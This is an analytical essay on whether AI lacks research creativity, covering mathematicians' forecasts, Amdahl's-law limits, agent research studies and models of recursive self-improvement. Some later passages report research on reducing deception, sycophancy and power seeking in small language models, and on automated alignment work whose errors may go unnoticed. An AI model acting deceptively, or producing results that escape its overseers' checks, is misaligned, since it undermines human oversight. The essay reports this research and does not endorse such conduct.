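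The clearest admission of error is in *When machines do math*, a mathematician's column published in The Indian Express in August 2026. The writer says that three years earlier many mathematicians, including the writer, had assumed that language models could retrieve information but not do original mathematical thinking, and concedes that this assumption "has not aged well". Because this is a recollection, it is weaker evidence of what mathematicians believed than a statement from 2023 would be.

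### Gowers in May and August

On 8 May 2026 Timothy Gowers described giving ChatGPT 5.5 Pro some questions by the mathematician Mel Nathanson. One concerns the sums made by adding two numbers from a set, or a number to itself. The set {0, 1, 2} gives five different sums and {0, 1, 3} gives six. A set of *k* whole numbers gives between 2*k* − 1 and *k*(*k* + 1)/2 different sums. Nathanson had shown that every count in this range is possible using numbers no larger than 2^*k* − 1, and asked whether smaller numbers would do.

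ChatGPT took 17 minutes to find a construction that needs only numbers up to some multiple of *k*². For a set of 20 numbers, 2^*k* − 1 is 1,048,575, while *k*² is 400. ChatGPT made this improvement by replacing the powers of 2 with a more efficient type of set that mathematicians already knew.

ChatGPT then extended Isaac Rajagopal's work on a harder version of the problem. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026), Gowers judged the result worth "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD", but added that it relied heavily on Rajagopal's ideas and that nobody would consider it amazing. In his own work with language models, he had found that they contributed usefully "without (yet) having game-changing ideas". He was almost certain his comments would be out of date within months.

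OpenAI announced the unit distance disproof twelve days later. A reader's comment on Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* quotes Gowers as saying that AI had now "solved a major open problem". By August, Gowers thought the gap might be a lack of "nose", and he said he was making no claim of the form "LLMs will never be able to do X".

Gowers's description of the gap therefore changed within three months, but he didn't break any commitment, because he had said "yet" in May and changed his mind in public when the evidence changed. Others had trouble keeping up too. On 10 September the mathematician Matt Baker explained in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker, 2026) that he had planned a post the previous week, when he heard that someone had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and was preparing one again when the Navier–Stokes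 news broke.

Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, reacted more strongly to OpenAI's October release. Mint's *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?* reports that he found 16 problems from his own area on the list. The next day he said on French radio that he had cried and that "they have annihilated my field of research", according to Revue21's *Maths et IA*. His reaction shows how much he thought AI could now do, but he was not saying that it had reached the results creatively.

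### Litt's bet

Litt made a much more precise prediction in March 2025. He bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not autonomously produce papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to human experts. Litt gave 3-to-1 odds, so he would break even on average with a 75% chance of winning.

*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025) gives more specific terms. The AI must produce number theory papers that match the quality of those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for at most $100,000 of computing each. It cannot receive detailed mathematical guidance, and Litt decides who wins. The standard in the other description, "the best few papers" of a year, is arguably higher than that of a typical *Annals* paper, so the two descriptions could lead to different verdicts.

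In an interview with Epoch AI, which The Algorithmic Bridge (2026) dates to January 2026, Litt said that models "have not really succeeded in solving problems where creativity is required". Weeks later, he wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet," in a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He wrote this before the unit distance disproof and the autumn's results. The two statements are compatible, because the first describes the models of January 2026 and the second is a forecast for 2030.

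The Riemann proof would not settle the bet, because Alpöge helped guide the work. The unit distance disproof was autonomous, but it would not settle the bet either, because it answered a question in geometry and OpenAI's model was not public. By August Litt had a different worry, and told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there was a chance of ending up in a world where "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost".

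### Forecasts that were too hopeful

Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. Kantor (2025) quotes the prediction in *L'IA mathématicienne*, a talk on the limits of AI in mathematics. No computer had done this by 1967. The prediction arguably came true in 1996, when William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a question from the 1930s about the axioms of Boolean algebra. But people had supplied the conjecture, so the computer had not discovered the theorem in the full sense.

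Kevin Weil's claim in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems was also wrong, though similar claims were true within months. Tao's forecasts were more accurate. AI Beat's *The Wrong First Move* reports that in 2023 he expected the AI of 2026 to be a trustworthy co-author in mathematics, and that in 2026 he credited ChatGPT Pro with a proof in one of his papers, though whether it is trustworthy is debatable. He also told Live Science, in *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that in the next few years AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures and solve some high-profile ones. Mint reports that OpenAI's October papers contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 families of open problems. We can't tell from that figure how many separate conjectures the papers settled, but the high-profile results came sooner than he suggested.

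Some cautious forecasts also held up. In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem of any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Under the rules in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the hardest problem was usually problem 6, but in certain cases it was problem 3. In 2024 Google's AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed, but problem 3 counted as the hardest that year, and AlphaProof failed to solve it. In 2025 the leading models solved every problem except the sixth, which Vatter calls "brutal" in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*. The event Christiano thought unlikely therefore didn't happen under these rules. In 2026, according to the Indian Express column, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 had solved all six problems.

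### Limits that still stand

In August 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author accepted in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026) that finding an unexpected connection is a form of creativity. But they had not yet seen an AI develop "a substantial new conceptual framework" to solve a problem. They expected that to change, probably "sooner rather than later". The summary of *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), a September conversation, similarly lists intuition, theory building and identifying the right questions as weaknesses of current models.

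June Huh, a Fields medallist, distinguishes a "new result" from a "new direction of thought". He says in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Fields Medalist June Huh questions AI’s ability* that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result followed a line of inquiry that people had opened. He asks whether an AI trained only on mathematics up to 1900 could match what people achieved over the next century. Like Sarnak's AlphaZero Test, his question compares a machine with a whole community.

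As of December 2026, no known result clearly refutes these claims, though specialists are still studying the Riemann proof. None of these critics says the limit is permanent, and Schneier and his co-author explicitly say it isn't. Their claims support the premise that current AI lacks some kind of creativity much more than the premise that it will continue to lack it.

### Does "creative" change its meaning when a machine succeeds?

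A common complaint is that people call a task creative until a machine does it, and then decide it never needed creativity. If they always do this, no achievement could count as evidence against their view. Litt warned in the Epoch AI interview that judging a problem's difficulty after seeing the solution "leads to goalpost moving".

The reply is that a machine's success can teach us something about the task. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. After Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter said he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. This was a reasonable conclusion, because Deep Blue relied on examining huge numbers of positions. A similar conclusion is harder to draw from the unit distance disproof, because the model's written reasoning doesn't look like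 an exhaustive search.

The reply doesn't rescue the limit argument, though, since it suggests that research needs less creativity than people thought.

To tell whether a critic has learned something or only redefined creativity, we can ask whether they stated the test beforehand and whether they accepted the result. A critic who accepts it can either grant that the machine was creative or admit that the test was bad and stop using it, while one who does neither has moved the standard.

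| Claim | Stated beforehand? | Response to results |
|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter: unbeatable chess needs general intelligence | Yes | Admitted that he was wrong about chess |
| Litt: no top-level autonomous papers by 2030 | Yes, with a deadline | Expects to lose |
| Bloom: no ideas soon that humans couldn't have | Yes, but ambiguously | Helped assess the unit distance disproof |
| Gowers: a proof as surprising as the cap set solution | Yes, without a deadline | Has apparently not said that any result passes |
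| Huh: rediscover a century of mathematics | Yes, for future systems | Nobody seems to have run the test |

By this rule, none of the five has clearly moved the standard. Gowers's test could still shift, because it depends on what surprises him. The Next Web predicts that when a candidate appears, people will argue about whether its method was already in the training data.

Other statements came after the successes they discuss. Collas called theorems the "residue" of mathematics in August 2026. Shortly after the Riemann announcement, Techno-Science asked in *After Claude’s breakthrough, will mathematicians change careers?* whether "true genius" lies in asking the question. The idea behind both statements is old, although their timing looks suspicious. William Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is only part of this. People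 held this view before the machines succeeded, so it can't be just an excuse for dismissing those successes, but some may now find it more attractive because it lets them do so.

### How far does the pattern extend?

Suppose ten claims about what AI can't do have come to a test and all ten have failed. If we knew nothing else, a standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, would put the chance that the next one fails at

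(10 + 1)/(10 + 2) ≈ 92%.

This figure would be far too confident, because people remember and quote the predictions that look foolish. If critics made 40 claims and only ten have failed so far, a list of the ten failures leaves out the other 30. Claims without a deadline make the problem worse. "AI will never build a theory" could be proven false at any time but can never be proven true, so a list of settled claims of this kind would contain only failures, even if most of the claims were true.

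The 2026 failures of these claims are also closely related. Companies trained the successful models in similar ways, so one advance may have overturned several claims at once, and we shouldn't count each failure as separate evidence. Machines tend to pass the easier barriers first, so the remaining ones may be harder.

Forecasts with deadlines are fairer evidence, because they can turn out right or wrong. Of those above, Simon's was far too hopeful, while Tao's in 2024 and probably Litt's in 2025 were too cautious. This sample is small and consists of forecasts that people found worth quoting, but it suggests that since 2024 well-informed mathematicians have underestimated AI more often than they have overestimated it. Revue21 describes a short story that Richard Schwartz published in September 2026, in which AI proves the Riemann hypothesis in 2035. That date was also too cautious, as Alpöge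 announced his proof about two months after the story appeared.

The record is therefore a good reason to reject the argument that AI will never do something because it hasn't done it yet, but a much weaker reason to expect a particular breakthrough by a particular date. Predicting a breakthrough requires looking at why someone thinks a limit will last. They might think models only recombine what they have read. The results of 2026 already count against that reason, because recombination went further than many people expected. They might instead think the limit will last because developers have no good way to reward a model for useful definitions. The 2026 results hardly test this, since nearly all of them answered questions that people had already asked.

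## How much of research would a lack of creativity hold up?

If humans always had to do some creative step in research, such as inventing new concepts, AI could still do the rest. The limit on automation would depend on how much of research that step takes up.

### The part that doesn't speed up

A formula that computer scientists call Amdahl's law gives a first estimate. If *c* is the share of a project's time that AI can't speed up, and AI makes the rest *s* times as fast, then

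speed-up = 1 / (*c* + (1 − *c*)/*s*).

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and the researchers spend 10 of them having ideas. If AI does the other 90 days' work 50 times as fast, the project takes 10 + 1.8 = 11.8 days, which is about 8.5 times as fast. If the ideas take 30 days, the project takes 31.4 days and is only about 3.2 times as fast. However fast the AI becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/*c*, where *c* is the fraction of the original time spent having ideas.

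| Share that can't speed up | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest 50 times as fast | Rest instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 33.6 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The limit argument could therefore be correct and still make little practical difference. With *c* at 10%, each project still needs people, but only a tenth as much of their time. Having ideas would then take up 10 of the shortened project's 11.8 days. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI likewise expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

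Work that isn't creative can hold up a project. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic found that once Claude wrote more of the company's code, the main constraint was how fast people could review it. Reviewing code takes attention and judgement, but people don't usually mean that kind of work when they say that research needs creativity.

The Decoder describes a future that Anthropic considers possible, in which people still decide the direction of the work but a company of 100 people does what would now take 10,000 or even 100,000. Output per person can rise a hundredfold only if people still do at most 1% of the present work, and a thousandfold only if they do at most 0.1%. The scenario therefore assumes that choosing a direction takes very little time.

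The formula treats a project as a fixed list of tasks, but researchers change what they do when some tasks become much faster. If an experiment takes an hour rather than a month, they can run ten instead of spending a week choosing one. A researcher can also think about a second project while AI works on the first.

A machine can also sometimes make up for worse ideas by trying more of them. Suppose an expert spends ten days choosing an approach that has a 50% chance of working, while each of a machine's attempts has a 2% chance. If the attempts are independent, 35 of them have a 51% chance of including at least one that works. At an hour each, they take about a day and a half. But if no automatic test can identify a successful attempt, someone has to examine all 35, and the human share of the work may grow.

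### From a proof to a textbook

Tao's August 2026 essay assumes rather than argues that AI will become good at research mathematics, and asks what mathematicians want from solving problems. He divides solving a problem into five stages. Someone has to generate a proof, verify it and explain it clearly. Other mathematicians then have to digest and accept the result, and work it into the definitive theory of the field, as textbooks present it.

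Generating a proof is the stage that most obviously needs creativity, and AI made rapid progress on it in 2026. Verifying a proof needs almost no creativity if there is a Lean version with the right formal statement. Explaining a proof needs some, because the writer has to recognise which step matters. Tao finds that AI-written proofs often explain trivial steps at length and new ones too briefly, but he expects them to improve considerably.

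Tao also thinks a proof can be too polished. In a proof written by a person, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows readers where the difficulty lies. Tao came to understand how the mathematician Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through Bourgain's papers, which had frustrated him when he was younger.

Acceptance depends on human attention. Editors and referees do most of the reviewing voluntarily, and Tao calls the process "slow and human" by nature, so authors and their tools can't secure acceptance on their own. The textbook stage needs attention and probably creativity too. Mathematicians have to state the result in its natural generality, find the right proof rather than the first one, and connect the result to neighbouring ones. Tao considers this stage the slowest and most valuable, and the one where AI can help least.

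The Riemann hypothesis illustrates how little of the delay may come from finding a proof. The proof took about six weeks, but the Clay Institute's two-year wait means the award could come no sooner than 110 weeks after the work began. A more creative machine would not shorten that wait, so even an instant proof would have made the whole process only about 1.06 times as fast.

Whether slow acceptance holds up research depends on what the research is for. Other mathematicians and machines can use a theorem as soon as Lean has checked it. Tao replies that many applications become possible only after people have fully digested a theory, and that AI systems learned their mathematics from theories that people had already organized. He also suggests that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. If journals adopted this rule, human understanding would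 limit the number of publications, however creative the machines were.

Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes identifying the human share of a paper by subtracting everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. He would give credit for what remains, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or organising a theory. He compares AI to high-speed rail, which takes people further but doesn't choose their destination. By this measure, the human share shrinks whenever the tools improve, so it can't show that any part of that share is permanent.

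### How typical is mathematics?

Guo thinks AI tools work best with an "explicit local objective", meaning that someone can test each candidate, compare it with others and reject it. Mathematics has such objectives unusually often, and it doesn't need a laboratory.

In the empirical sciences, experiments often limit how fast research can go. A trial that follows patients for five years takes just as long whether a person or an AI had the idea for the drug. If experiments take up 60% of the research time in a field and AI makes everything else instant, including coming up with ideas, research becomes only 1.7 times as fast. In such fields, a lack of creativity is less likely to be the main thing holding research back. But it is also harder to make up for by testing many ideas, because nobody can run a thousand five-year trials to find out which idea was good.

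AI research lies in between. Its experiments run on computers, and many of its problems come with a score to improve, but others have no clear test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, includes vaguely defined tasks that are hard to supervise. An automated programme could therefore produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice.

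### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI on questions of this less structured type in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took one question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tables was built to handle.

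They gave each question to Claude Opus 4.8 running as an agent, meaning a language model that can use tools and carry out long tasks. Each agent had $3,000 worth of model use, rented processors and six days, including an extension. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

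The two agents started with reasonable ideas. Reviewers said they had first tried similar hypotheses themselves. But the agents tested theirs on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, and both dropped their most ambitious aims within about ten hours. They ended up writing about negative results. One agent concluded from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed, which reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".

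AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws while there was still time to fix them. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They never started over with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failures partly to a lack of creative problem solving, but some of their coauthors blame poor reasoning or a tendency to get locked into one approach. The scores partly support the coauthors, since both papers scored at least as well for originality (3 and 2 out of 4) as for quality, clarity or significance. But the reviewers thought both papers relied mainly on earlier work, and redesigning a failed experiment can take creativity too. If the main problem is giving up on good ideas too early, better judgement about what counts as a fair test might fix much of that problem.

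Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had failed. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which may have affected how they interpreted the logs. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions went wrong in similar ways. Both models are older than the leading systems of December 2026, so the study is weak evidence about what those systems can do.

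### Thirty human ideas against 150 attempts

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better when it had a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. These included deception and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Two of the three researchers have ties to Anthropic.

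On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new result − old result) / (1 − old result).

A model that improves from 60% to 80% closes half of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the scores on three to five tests. This mean was zero if the model failed to improve on even one test, so a method had to work on all of them.

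For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for the same tests. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison favoured the agents because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Taking the best of many noisy scores also inflates the result. If 150 methods were equally good but random error had a standard deviation of 2 points, the top one would score about 5 points above the average. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison of human and machine ideas.

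It is better evidence that repeated attempts can substitute for originality. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach, which came from earlier research. Across the ten behaviours, the variety of methods stayed the same or fell slightly while the scores kept rising.

Forcing the agents to be more original had mixed effects. In two extra runs, another model rejected proposals it rated as not novel enough. For sycophancy, the winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. In separate behaviour tests, the more novel method did worse on sycophancy, but a similar change did much better on power seeking.

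Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that expert direction adds little on problems of this kind. But people had already chosen the behaviours to study and the tests to use, and all the agents had read research by people, so the experiment doesn't show that AI can decide what is worth measuring.

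### Who sets the priorities at AI companies?

Company research includes both kinds of work. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

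People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. When agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had to intervene in more than half of them. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text agents produced. This doesn't show that agents plan badly, because a one-page plan can lead to thousands of lines of code, and researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves.

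In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described a similar shift, with people delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but said that fully autonomous self-improvement was not yet happening. The post compares research decisions by Claude with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better than the researchers 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites this comparison as evidence that AI is contributing to research.

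That comparison is relevant to research taste, but it comes from the company that makes the model. A system can also make good individual decisions during a project that wasn't worth starting. Cunningham and colleagues list taste among the things their model doesn't yet include.

Other figures come from surveys that ask staff about their own productivity. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, warns in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. It also criticises Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. By the formula above, for example, a project can become 8.5 times as fast while humans still do a tenth of the original work.

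### Can AI research speed itself up?

AI research differs from other fields because its results can improve the researcher. Better AI may find better ways to train AI, which would in turn produce still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. In their simplified model, the condition is

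*a* × *b* × *k* > 1.

Here *a* is the growth rate of training efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which they estimate at about 1. The factor *b* is the proportional gain in research effort when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines many benchmarks. The factor *k* is the number of index points AI gains when training becomes about 2.7 times as efficient, which they estimate at 6.5. So *b* has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

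Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate is lower, at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and Anthropic staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point, since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be increasing.

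A lack of creativity could weaken this loop. If 10% of the work can't speed up, making the rest 8 times as fast instead of 4 times raises the overall speed by 53%. Going from 64 to 128 times as fast raises it by only about 7%. Each further improvement adds less unless AI takes over some of the remaining human work.

Cunningham and colleagues name a lack of taste as one possible bottleneck, along with shortages of data and of computing power for training and experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from four AI companies to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive. In METR (2026), two of the economists behind the model write that the evidence for any of the bottlenecks they discuss is not overwhelming, and that they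 can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model and finds that AI research can progress rapidly without a self-sustaining loop, even if the effects of each improvement fade instead of building on one another. A creative step that only people could do might therefore prevent runaway acceleration but still leave AI research several times as fast as before.
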